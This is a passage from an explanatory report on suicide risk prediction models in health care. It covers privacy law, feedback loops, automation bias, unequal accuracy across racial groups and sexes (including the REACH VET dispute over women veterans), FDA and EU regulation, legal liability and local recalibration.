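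In 2021, UnitedHealth agreed to pay $14.3 million to settle allegations by New York's attorney general that it had unlawfully denied mental health coverage. Becker's Behavioral Health's *UnitedHealth mental health policies put patient care at risk* reports that the company promised to stop using ALERT, but only for plans in New York and those under federal jurisdiction. UnitedHealth also settled with California and Massachusetts. InsuranceNewsNet describes the programme as having been "deemed illegal" in three states by the end of 2021, though a settlement is weaker evidence of illegality than a court ruling. ProPublica found that Optum, the subsidiary that manages UnitedHealth's mental health coverage, was still flagging patients who had more than 30 sessions in eight months. Someone who sees a therapist every week would reach 30 sessions in about seven months.

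Privacy law offers limited protection against this kind of reuse. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets hospitals and health insurers use patient data without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and their own operations, which include reviewing whether care was necessary. An insurer that calculates a risk score from its own claims data doesn't need to get the score from anyone else.

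Employers, courts and military commanders are in a different position because they would normally have to get the score from a health service:

- **Employers.** A clinic generally needs the patient's written authorisation before it can give an employer information from the record.
- **Courts.** A clinic may disclose what a court order specifies. HIPAA gives extra protection to a therapist's separate private notes, but a risk score in the main record is not one of these.
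- **Military commanders.** HIPAA permits some disclosures about serving personnel when commanders need the information for a military mission. Defense Department policy presumes that clinicians will *not* tell a commander that someone has sought mental health care, but it makes exceptions, including for a serious risk of self-harm.

The military exception makes it important not to confuse a flag with a clinical finding. Most flags are false alarms, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a soldier is in serious danger. A soldier who expects a commander to hear about a high score may also answer the next questionnaire less honestly.

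One patient whom Yarborough and colleagues interviewed had tried to get life insurance and feared that insurers would use risk information to refuse people. HIPAA does not apply to life insurers, which commonly ask applicants to authorise the release of their medical records. A score in those records could be released too. A service can reduce that risk by deleting out-of-date scores or keeping scores outside the main record, though staff would then find it harder to check what clinicians had known.

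The European Union's data protection law is stricter in some respects. It treats health data as a special category that organisations may use only on specific grounds, and it restricts decisions that seriously affect a person if a computer makes them without meaningful human involvement. This restriction does little to protect people if the human involved always follows the score.

### How acting on scores spoils later data

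A model that leads to effective help will start to look inaccurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that this happens because developers fit the model to patients whose care it had not influenced, but once clinicians act on its predictions, they prevent some of the predicted events.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that, without extra help, 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of attempting suicide within a year. About 100 of them would be expected to do so. The clinic flags them all, and its help prevents 25 of those attempts. Anyone who tests the model afterwards will find that 7.5% of the patients attempted suicide and may conclude that the model overstates the risk. If the developers refit it to the new data, similar patients will score 7.5%. A clinic with a threshold of 8% will no longer flag them, so they will lose the extra help and their risk will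 return to 10%.

The size of the distortion depends on how many patients get help and how well it works:

observed risk = r × (1 − c × e)

Here r is the risk without help, c is the share of flagged patients who receive it, and e is the share of their attempts it prevents. If a clinic helped every flagged patient and prevented a quarter of their attempts, observed risk would fall by 25%. Vanderbilt's clinicians documented an assessment after 22% of pop-ups. If a clinic helped only that share of flagged patients and prevented 17% of their attempts, observed risk would fall by less than 4%. This distortion has probably been small in suicide risk models so far, and Harris and colleagues consider it minimal for REACH VET, but it would become a serious problem if the programmes prevented a large share of attempts.

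Acting on a prediction can also help make it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure whose chance of survival a model estimates at 9%. Because the estimate is below 10%, doctors withhold a machine that could oxygenate the patient's blood, and the patient dies. After the model is updated with data from that death, it estimates an even lower chance for the next such patient. A suicide risk model could create a similar loop if high scores led to compulsory admission and admission itself raised the risk of suicide, but there seems to be no documented case.

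Clinicians' judgements can also affect the data before any model is in use. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Dutch mental health service built a model from the records of 5,044 patients. Staff had not given suicide questionnaires equally to all patients, so using the answers as predictors risked bias. If staff mostly give a questionnaire to people they already worry about, a model trained on the answers may produce scores that reflect the staff's worry instead of the patient's risk. Two of the service's registers also gave different numbers of suicidal incidents, partly because one included only severe cases.

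The Dutch team plans to retrain its model regularly once it is in use, so later versions will be trained on patients whose care earlier scores had changed. Never updating the model would avoid this problem, but the model would become outdated, as happened with REACH VET's 2017 coefficients. A better approach is to record who was flagged, when, and what help they received, and to account for that help when refitting the model. This adjustment will be incomplete, because clinicians choose whom to help partly for reasons that are not in the record. Introducing flags at randomly chosen dates, as in the trial by Stumbo and colleagues, gives developers a group of similar patients whose care the model has not yet affected.

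### Safeguards that researchers have tried

Most tests of safeguards against over-reliance come from general medicine and suggest that training alone is not enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six hypothetical patients and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six ChatGPT answers. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given unaltered advice (an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points).

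The trial had no group without AI advice, so part of that gap may come from losing good advice in three cases rather than from receiving bad advice. The trial therefore doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without the chatbot. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Warnings beside the advice have shown more promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT's help, and three of its answers again contained errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each answer, based on the average of ratings from three other AI models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

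Only part of this would transfer easily to suicide risk. A clinic could print the PPV beside each flag, for example "about 5 in 100 patients with this score attempt suicide within 90 days", which might discourage both panic and complacency. The traffic light would be harder to copy, because other AI models can often detect a wrong diagnosis from the same case description but cannot predict from the same health record which flagged patient will attempt suicide.

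Giving clinicians more control is another option. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, 22 physicians chose an antidepressant, first on their own and then with AI predictions of remission and side effects. They found the system most useful when they could decide how much weight to give each prediction, and they also revised their first choice most often with this version. The experiment by Jacobs and colleagues showed that more revisions do not necessarily lead to better choices. But if clinicians record their judgement before they see the prediction, a service can at least see when the tool changed their minds and later check whether the change was for the better.

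## For which patients do the scores work worse?

The clearest evidence of unequal accuracy comes from a US model for predicting suicide deaths, which missed more than 90% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The US veterans' health service's first REACH VET model rarely gave its highest scores to older veterans who later died by suicide. The way it assessed women's risk led to a public dispute.

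### How one threshold can fail a group

Developers usually fit a model to predict as well as possible across all patients, so the largest group has the most influence on it. A small group may have too few suicide attempts or deaths for the model to capture the warning signs that matter most in that group. Its members may also see clinicians less often, which leaves fewer diagnoses and past attempts in their records. If officials or clinicians tend to record the group's suicides and attempts as accidents, the model will underestimate the group's risk. The model may also omit a risk factor that mainly affects one group.

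Incomplete records alone can make a model miss a larger share of the patients at risk in one group than in another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a health service has 90,000 patients in group A and 10,000 in group B, and 1% of each group will attempt suicide within a year. In both groups, half of those who will attempt suicide have a serious psychiatric history, as do 10% of the others. The model flags everyone whose record shows such a history, but the records show 90% of these histories in group A and 40% in group B.

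| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will attempt suicide | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, of those who will attempt | 405 | 20 | 425 |
| Sensitivity | 45% | 20% | 42.5% |
| False alarms | 8,019 | 396 | 8,415 |
| PPV | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The overall sensitivity is close to group A's, so testing the score on all patients together would barely reveal the problem. The PPV would not reveal it at all, because a flag is just as likely to be correct in group B as in group A. The people harmed are the 80 in group B who will attempt suicide but are not flagged.

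### Race and ethnicity in models of suicide death

R. Yates Coley and colleagues tested two suicide prediction models separately in each racial and ethnic group, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021). They used data from nearly 14 million visits to mental health specialists in seven US health systems between 2009 and 2017. Of the 1.4 million patients, 768 died by suicide within 90 days of a visit.

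One model was a logistic regression that used the LASSO to select predictors, and the other was a random forest. Both could use race and ethnicity as predictors. The team expected the random forest to be more accurate across groups, because it can learn that a past attempt, for example, means something different in one group than in another. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) gives the results:

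| Patients | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 0.640 | 0.676 |

The gaps in sensitivity were much larger. When one of the models flagged the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk, it identified nearly half of the suicide deaths among White patients but about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

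The model may have failed these groups in different ways. It could barely rank American Indian and Alaska Native patients by risk, with an AUC of about 0.6, but it ranked Black patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.775. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an AUC of 0.775 should give a sensitivity of about 28% if the model flags 5% of Black patients' visits. The actual sensitivity was near 7%, which suggests that Black patients' scores were generally low, so few reached the threshold set for everyone. A lower threshold might have found many more deaths among Black patients, but for American Indian and Alaska Native patients it would mostly have added false alarms. This is only an inference, and Gregory Simon, one of the researchers, said that the samples may have been too small.

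Coley and colleagues suggest that these patients have less access to mental health care, are less likely to be diagnosed when they have access, and may have their suicides recorded as accidents. The poor results for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity fit the first explanation, because some of those patients may rarely see a clinician.

There is some evidence for the last explanation too. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* examined 105,946 US deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials had recorded as suicides or as injuries of undetermined intent. After adjustment, the odds of an undetermined ruling were 2.4 times as high for Black people as for White people, and 1.2 times as high for Hispanic people. Some of the undetermined deaths will have been accidents. The usual method of counting undetermined deaths as suicides also misses suicides that officials recorded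 as accidents.

Coley advises testing every model in each racial and ethnic group, and pausing before introducing one that performs unevenly. Kaiser Permanente Washington audited the model it uses in its clinics to predict suicide attempts and found no racial or ethnic disparities. Attempts are far more common than deaths, so a model that predicts attempts has more cases to learn from in every group. But an audit can only compare flags with recorded attempts. If clinicians often fail to recognise or record attempts in one group, a model can pass the audit and still miss many of the people in that group who need help.

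Some groups are also too small for a useful audit. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* found a sensitivity of zero for Black patients in some of its tests, but one test set had only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, and another had 12. A model with a true sensitivity of 20% would miss all 12 about 7% of the time. The paper's models also did worse for Hispanic patients, while Coley's models were at least as good for them as for White patients, so a fair result for one model is weak evidence that another will be fair.

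Some tests of the scores include few or no recorded American Indian and Alaska Native patients. According to *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, the test of Vanderbilt's model on 77,973 patients did not report any. In the test of the Mental Health Research Network's primary care models, they accounted for 1.1% of visits. The high AUCs from those tests are therefore almost no evidence of how well the models work for these patients.

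### The dispute over women veterans

The first REACH VET model, which the veterans' service used from 2017 to 2025, included sex and race among its 61 variables. *Women Veterans*, published in February 2024 by the charity Disabled American Veterans (DAV), lists indicators for being male, White and non-White, and two more for men who are divorced or widowed. The model had no variable for military sexual trauma, meaning sexual assault or harassment during service, or for violence by a partner. Both are linked to a higher risk of suicide among women veterans. DAV objected that the model used men as its baseline and might miss women at risk. Mathis (2024) put DAV's case to a Senate committee that April in *Statement of Naomi Mathis*, and welcomed the news that the service was already revising the model.

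In May, a Fuller Project investigation, also published in The Markup as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), brought the dispute to a wider public. Leaving military sexual trauma out of the algorithm matters most for women, because about one in three women and one in 50 men report it when the V.A. screens veterans. Matthew Miller, the V.A.'s head of suicide prevention, said the developers had considered it along with hundreds of other variables, but it was not among the most powerful predictors. He also said that divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide in men but not in women.

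According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, the VA denied that the model favoured men. It said the model prioritised whoever was at highest risk, although "being male does have a positive value", and that it had tested the model for fairness across key groups. But the VA would not give the Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged without a formal freedom of information request, so outsiders could not check how many of the women at risk the model was finding.

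The service was right that male veterans are at higher risk. DAV's own report gives suicide rates of 35.9 per 100,000 for men and 17.5 for women. The women's rate rose 24% between 2020 and 2021, compared with 6% for men, but was still about half the men's rate. A model that ignored sex would tend to overstate women's risk and understate men's.

However, a single threshold can turn a twofold difference in risk into a much larger difference in who gets help. Suppose a model ranks patients equally well within each sex (AUC 0.80), its scores follow bell curves, and women have half the odds of suicide of men with the same history. A threshold that flags 0.1% of men would flag about 0.012% of women. Among patients who will die by suicide, it would flag 2.9% of the men and 0.7% of the women. Flagging the 0.1% of women with the highest scores would raise the figure for women to 2.9%, but their average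 risk would be about half that of the flagged men.

DAV's complaint about a male baseline is not quite accurate, because a positive value for being male raises men's scores and leaves women's unchanged. The stronger objection is that the model was trained mostly on data from men. Women make up roughly a tenth of the service's patients and, at the rates above, about one in 20 of those who die by suicide. A risk factor that affects mainly women could therefore barely improve accuracy across all patients and still be important for women. Miller's explanation does not rule this out. Military sexual trauma might also add little because the model already includes some of its consequences, such as depression. Developers would have to test military sexual trauma as a variable among women to find out.

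In September 2024, Senator Jon Tester introduced a bill that would require the service to add both missing factors within 60 days of enactment. The service said it was already updating the model and considering both factors, along with pregnancy and conditions such as endometriosis, according to The Markup's *Bill Would Force V.A. to Overhaul Suicide Prevention Algorithm* (2024).

### What changed in version 2.0

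The service introduced version 2.0 in June 2025. It includes military sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Mathis's testimony shows that the revision had begun before the investigation appeared, although *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* presents it as a response to the 2024 criticism. The criticism may still have influenced the choice of variables.

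*Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the 2026 *BMJ Mental Health* paper on the new model, reports "equitable performance across demographic groups". It also reports that the model identifies more cases than before and concentrates risk more strongly in the highest-scoring group. The developers combined several statistical methods and used the records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. The model has 650 predictors, including characteristics of the area where a veteran lives.

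The summary gives no figures for any group and does not define "equitable", which could refer to the AUC, calibration, PPV or sensitivity. These measures can conflict. In the example of groups A and B, the PPV was identical but sensitivity was more than twice as high in one group. In the example of men and women, the model ranked both sexes equally well, but the share of future suicide deaths it identified was four times as large among men as among women. To judge whether version 2.0 is fairer to women, a reader would need its sensitivity among women at the threshold the service uses. The model's data also end before 2021, when the suicide rate among women veterans rose sharply, so the model may not reflect whatever caused the rise.

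In the department's funding law for fiscal 2026, Congress nevertheless encouraged it to use predictive modelling to prevent suicide, and allocated $698 million to suicide prevention as a whole.

### Veterans in the criminal justice system

The first model also had no variable for arrest, jail or prison, although veterans with recent legal trouble have one of the highest suicide rates among the service's patients. Harris and colleagues compared the model's accuracy in 2018 for this group with its accuracy for all patients. They identified the group by visits to the service's programmes for veterans in courts, jails and prisons.

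| | All patients | Justice-involved veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients | 6,277,109 | 49,101 |
| Share flagged | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Suicide deaths missed | 98.1% | 82.4% |
| PPV, suicide deaths | 0.054% | 0.1% |
| Attempts and deaths missed | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| PPV, attempts and deaths | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Rate of attempts and deaths, flagged v. unflagged | 170 times | 26 times |

Despite the missing variable, the model missed a smaller share of the attempts and deaths in this group, mainly because it flagged these veterans 15 times as often. It probably did so because many of them have other risk factors that it includes, such as homelessness and substance use disorders. Within the group, it was worse at identifying who was most at risk, as the bottom row shows. The figures for deaths are very uncertain because only about three flagged veterans in this group died by suicide in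 the five months studied. The share of deaths missed could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

*Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* tested two ways to improve on this, refitting the model to justice-involved veterans and adding predictors related to legal trouble. Refitting helped more, but neither helped much. Refitting raised the PPV by 0.7 percentage points and cut the share of missed events by almost 2 points, which amounts to about five more correct flags a month, and the model identified no more of the suicide deaths. Adding military sexual trauma as a predictor in version 2.0 may likewise help women less than either side in the dispute expected.

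### Veterans who died without a high score

Levis, Dimambro and colleagues (2024) looked up the last monthly REACH VET score of 4,810 patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018 (*Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk*). They counted the top 1% of scores as high risk, a group about ten times as large as the one the programme flags. Even so, only 452 of the 4,810 (9.4%) were in that group. The table shows how this percentage varied by race and age.

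| Veterans who died by suicide | Score in the top 1% | Score in roughly the lowest three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10.1% | 49.1% |
| Native American or Pacific Islander | 7.2% | 63.1% |
| Black | 5.9% | 64.3% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 13.1% | 38.4% |
| Aged 75 or over | 1.8% | 68.3% |

The middle column shows the model's sensitivity in each group at a 1% threshold, which was seven times as high for the youngest veterans as for the oldest. The racial differences in the last column are less reliable because the percentages are hard to reconcile. Only 45.9% of all the veterans who died had scores that low, yet the figure is 49% for White veterans and more than 60% for the two other groups.

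Veterans with low scores were also more likely to be married and to have physical illnesses. They used less mental health care, and their records had more gaps. Clinicians tended to overlook the same people. Their own high-risk flag was 58 times as common among veterans with scores in the top 1% as among those with low scores. So if a clinician missed the risk in an older veteran with little psychiatric history, the model was unlikely to catch it.

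Concentrating on the patients at highest risk could make these gaps wider. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher who helped to refine the first model, argues in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* for a separate model that covers only veterans who have recently been in hospital. He says that, for the same money, it would find three times as many of those who die by suicide. That may be the best use of a limited budget, but it would do little for people who rarely seek care. No model based on the department's records can score veterans who don't use its services. About half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had received neither health care nor benefits from the department.

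### Does removing race help?

Nobody seems to have published a test of how removing race from a suicide risk model affects each group, but the effect is roughly predictable. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for race adds the same amount to the log odds of everyone in a group. Removing it moves all their scores up or down together but leaves their order much the same. This can change how many people in the group cross the threshold, but it can't do much to improve a poor ranking like the one Coley and colleagues found for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

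Whether removing race from the model helps depends on why the group's scores were different. Suppose a model estimates a 4% risk of a suicide attempt for White patients with a certain history and 2% for Black patients with the same history, and 90% of these patients are White. Without race, the model would estimate about 3.8% for all of them, so a 3% threshold would flag the Black patients as well as the White patients. If clinicians had recorded half of the Black patients' attempts as accidents, these patients' true risk was 4%, and removing race has corrected an error. If 2% was right, the new estimate is nearly twice the true risk, and 98% of the new flags are false alarms.

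The effect is reversed for a small group whose risk is higher than that of other patients with the same history. If the group's true risk were 6%, removing race would lower its estimated risk to about 4.2%, and a clinic with a 5% threshold would stop flagging these patients.

Flagging more patients in a group helps that group only if the response to the flags does more good than harm. Removing race as a predictor may also change less than expected, because other predictors can carry some of the same information. In version 2.0, the characteristics of a veteran's neighbourhood might carry some of it.

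Asking patients directly about suicide may help more than adjusting the model when their records are incomplete. When Parkland introduced universal screening, some of the largest relative increases in identified risk were among older adults and Black patients, two of the groups in which the first REACH VET model missed the most deaths.

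## Who checks these tools, and who answers for their errors?

In the United States, a hospital can often start using a suicide risk model that no regulator has checked. The European Union has stricter rules, but its AI requirements for medical devices do not apply until August 2028. The health service that uses the model is therefore left to do most of the checking, and it may also take much of the blame if a patient dies.

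### The US test for a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
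3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance is not binding. None of its examples concerns suicide, so a developer whose model shows clinicians a patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days has to reason from examples about other illnesses.

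A model that uses only diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits should meet the first two conditions. Experimental depression tools that analyse voice recordings would probably fail the first condition, because the FDA counts software that diagnoses infections from the sound of coughs or speech as a device.

The third condition is harder to apply. FDA's 2022 guidance stated that a risk score for a specific disease or condition failed it. As Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain, the 2026 version drops that statement but stops short of saying that risk scores pass. Instead, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples suggest where the limits are:

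| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulates as a device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Regulates as a device |
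| Detects a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis and alerts staff | Regulates as a device |

FDA regulates tools that predict risk over 24 hours but not over 90 days, and a 30-day prediction falls between the two. Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unclear which prediction periods fall outside FDA review, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has still not explained when a decision is "time critical".

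The action expected of the clinician probably matters as much as the period. A monthly list that leads to a review of each patient's care resembles the transplant example. A pop-up during a visit looks more like the sepsis alarm. But a hospital could argue that the pop-up only prompts staff to ask screening questions, and FDA does not treat reminders for preventive care as devices if they meet the other conditions. That argument would be reasonable for Vanderbilt's alert, which led to a screening form, but weak for an alert that told staff not to let a patient leave.

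Many suicide models would have the most trouble meeting the fourth condition. FDA recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, along with relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because clinicians cannot see which variables influenced the result. Clinicians interviewed by Yarborough and colleagues had the same complaint about suicide risk scores. An unexplained score would probably be a device, and FDA's promise not to enforce would not cover it.

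FDA also gives an example from depression care. Software that ranks treatments using a database of clinical studies is a device if it does not show the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A US version of PETRUSHKA, the tool for choosing antidepressants, might count as a device for the same reason.

FDA does not check the accuracy of a model that meets all four conditions. It also doesn't check a model if it has chosen not to enforce the rules for it, but it can start enforcing them later.

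### Models that hospitals build for themselves

The Cures Act test depends on what software is for, so a hospital's model can be a device even if the hospital never sells it. In practice, FDA concentrates on manufacturers. Under its policy on medical apps, a licensed practitioner who makes software solely for their own practice is not a manufacturer, even if colleagues in the same group use it. The policy is less clear about a large hospital system that runs a model in dozens of clinics. A hospital that markets its model to others has a much weaker claim to the exception.

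Before their trial, Vanderbilt's researchers obtained approval or assent from the medical centre's ethics board, legal affairs office, the committees that oversee alerts and the programme for medical device regulation. They do not report whether the reviewers considered the model a medical device. They also met the lawyers in advance to avoid creating unintended liability for clinicians.

The ethics board let the researchers enrol patients without asking for consent. The researchers were concerned that asking might itself prompt a conversation about suicide, even when a clinician would reasonably have disagreed with the alert and not raised the subject. These reviews were more than the law clearly required, but all the reviewers worked for the institution that had built the model.

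### US disclosure rules that end in December 2026

Separate rules cover the software that holds health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who funded the tool, its intended use and population, its training data, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

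The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this disclosure, known as a model card, to a nutrition label. A hospital could use the card for a suicide risk model to find out whether the score predicts suicide attempts or suicide deaths, over what period and in which patients.

ONC has now abolished both requirements in a rule called HTI-5. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old requirements still stood in early December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still abolished the model card.

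ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters opposed the proposal, and some replied that the cards were really for the hospital staff who buy and oversee such tools. That reply is convincing for suicide models, because a committee can judge a model's calibration, which a clinician can't do during an appointment.

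The argument that safety can be left to FDA is also weak, because FDA has chosen not to regulate many of these tools. The discrimination rule requires hospitals that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. It does not require a general test of accuracy.

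The change will matter less for models that hospitals and researchers build themselves, because developers had to supply cards only for their own tools. For commercial products, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 items in the purchase contract and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software intended to predict disease. That would normally include a suicide risk model for psychiatric patients, though a developer might argue that suicide is an outcome rather than a disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A patient whose risk the model misses could die,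 so there is a strong case for class III. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product. Some older software can stay on the market under the previous rules until the end of 2028 if it meets certain conditions.

A European hospital can make a device for its own patients without review by a notified body. Among other conditions, it must not transfer the device to another organisation, and it must justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

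The AI Act adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, good-quality data, record-keeping and human oversight. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body. Industry groups wanted only the device rules to apply, but the EU rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk category.

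The EU postponed the duties through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to "stand-alone" systems on a separate list (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). That list includes emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. A score used to ration care could therefore come under the Act eight months before one that only informs treatment.

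A hospital's own model might not count as a high-risk device, because no notified body assesses it. European Commission guidelines from 2025 also suggest that some uses of logistic regression are not AI, which could exclude simple calculators such as OxMIS from the AI rules, though the device rules would still apply.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in 2025. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or preventing a mental health condition, and on how much it does with the data. A model that calculates a person's suicide risk to guide their care would probably count, because it does much more with the data than an on-screen PHQ-9 that only adds up the points. NHS England's guidance forbids English mental health services from using such a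 score to decide who gets treatment, even if the model complies with the device rules.

### Blame for ignoring a flag, or for following it

No court seems to have published a ruling on a flag from a suicide risk model. A court would probably apply ordinary negligence law and decide whether the clinician provided reasonable care and, if not, whether that failure caused the harm. A clinician can judge a patient's risk wrongly without being negligent.

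Alerts complicate this because they leave a record. Suppose, using figures close to Vanderbilt's, that a hospital shows 10,000 pop-ups, 0.45% of the flagged patients attempt suicide within 30 days, and clinicians document an assessment after 22% of pop-ups. About 45 attempts would follow a pop-up, around 35 of them with no documented assessment. Dismissing a pop-up would have done no harm in more than 99% of cases, but any lawsuits would come from those 35, where the record contains a warning and no response. A jury that knows how a case ended may give little weight to the thousands of false alarms.

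The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that US law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned. A doctor who gives standard care is usually safe from liability, even if the software recommended something better. As long as few clinics use suicide risk models, a doctor who ignores a flag may not breach the standard of care. That might change once most clinics act on these flags.

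A suicide flag usually prompts clinicians to ask the patient about suicidal thoughts, which is already standard care. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, 2,000 US adults judged doctors in invented cases. When the AI recommended standard care, participants blamed doctors less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. The safest response to a flag is therefore probably to ask, or to record a good reason for not asking.

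A court can find a health service at fault for a patient's suicide even if the estimated risk was low. *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2012) concerned a voluntary psychiatric inpatient who died by suicide after a hospital allowed her home for two days. An expert put the risk at about 5% on the first day, rising to 20% by the third. The UK Supreme Court held that this risk was "real and immediate" and that the hospital had violated the patient's right to life by failing to take reasonable steps. A flag that indicates a 5% risk over 90 days represents a much lower daily risk, averaging less than 0.06%, and the hospital in that case already knew the patient was at risk. Still, a health service could not assume that a court would dismiss such a flag because 95% of them are false alarms.

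A clinician who acts too forcefully on a flag also faces legal risk. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a state needs at least "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. A flag with a PPV of 5% falls far short of that standard without supporting clinical findings.

Developers may be liable too. Under a new EU directive, software counts as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients may still struggle to prove that a tool's failure to flag a risk was a defect, since even a good model misses many suicides.

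A hospital can protect patients and staff with a written policy on who responds to a flag, how quickly, and what they record. The policy should require only what staff can do. If it requires an assessment after every flag but clinicians record assessments for only one in five flags, the policy could become evidence against the hospital.

### What local checking involves

The best time to check a model is before clinicians see its scores, in a silent test like the one that revealed the Vanderbilt model's weakness in psychiatric settings. A hospital can also use the test to count daily flags, compare accuracy between groups of patients, and check whether the data arrive in time for the appointment.

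If the model ranks patients well but gives the wrong probabilities, the hospital can recalibrate it:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Here *a* raises or lowers every estimate, and *b* spreads the estimates out or pulls them together. Suppose flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 3.3% but only 0.45% attempt suicide. If the error is the same across all scores, *b* is 1 and *a* is about −2. A patient scored at 2% would then have an estimated risk of about 0.3%. A 2% threshold would flag only patients whose old score was at least 13%, so the hospital would have to choose a new threshold.

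After launch, someone has to watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, treatments or recording practices change. The obvious check is to compare the number of events among flagged patients with the number expected. If E events are expected, then in 95% of periods chance alone will move the count by no more than about 2/√E, as a proportion of E. The table applies this to observed rates from two programmes.

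| Flagged patients | Events expected | Variation due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt neurology clinics, attempts in six months | 2.7 | More than ±100% |
| REACH VET, suicide deaths in a year | 41 | ±31% |
| REACH VET, attempts and deaths in a month | 325 | ±11% |

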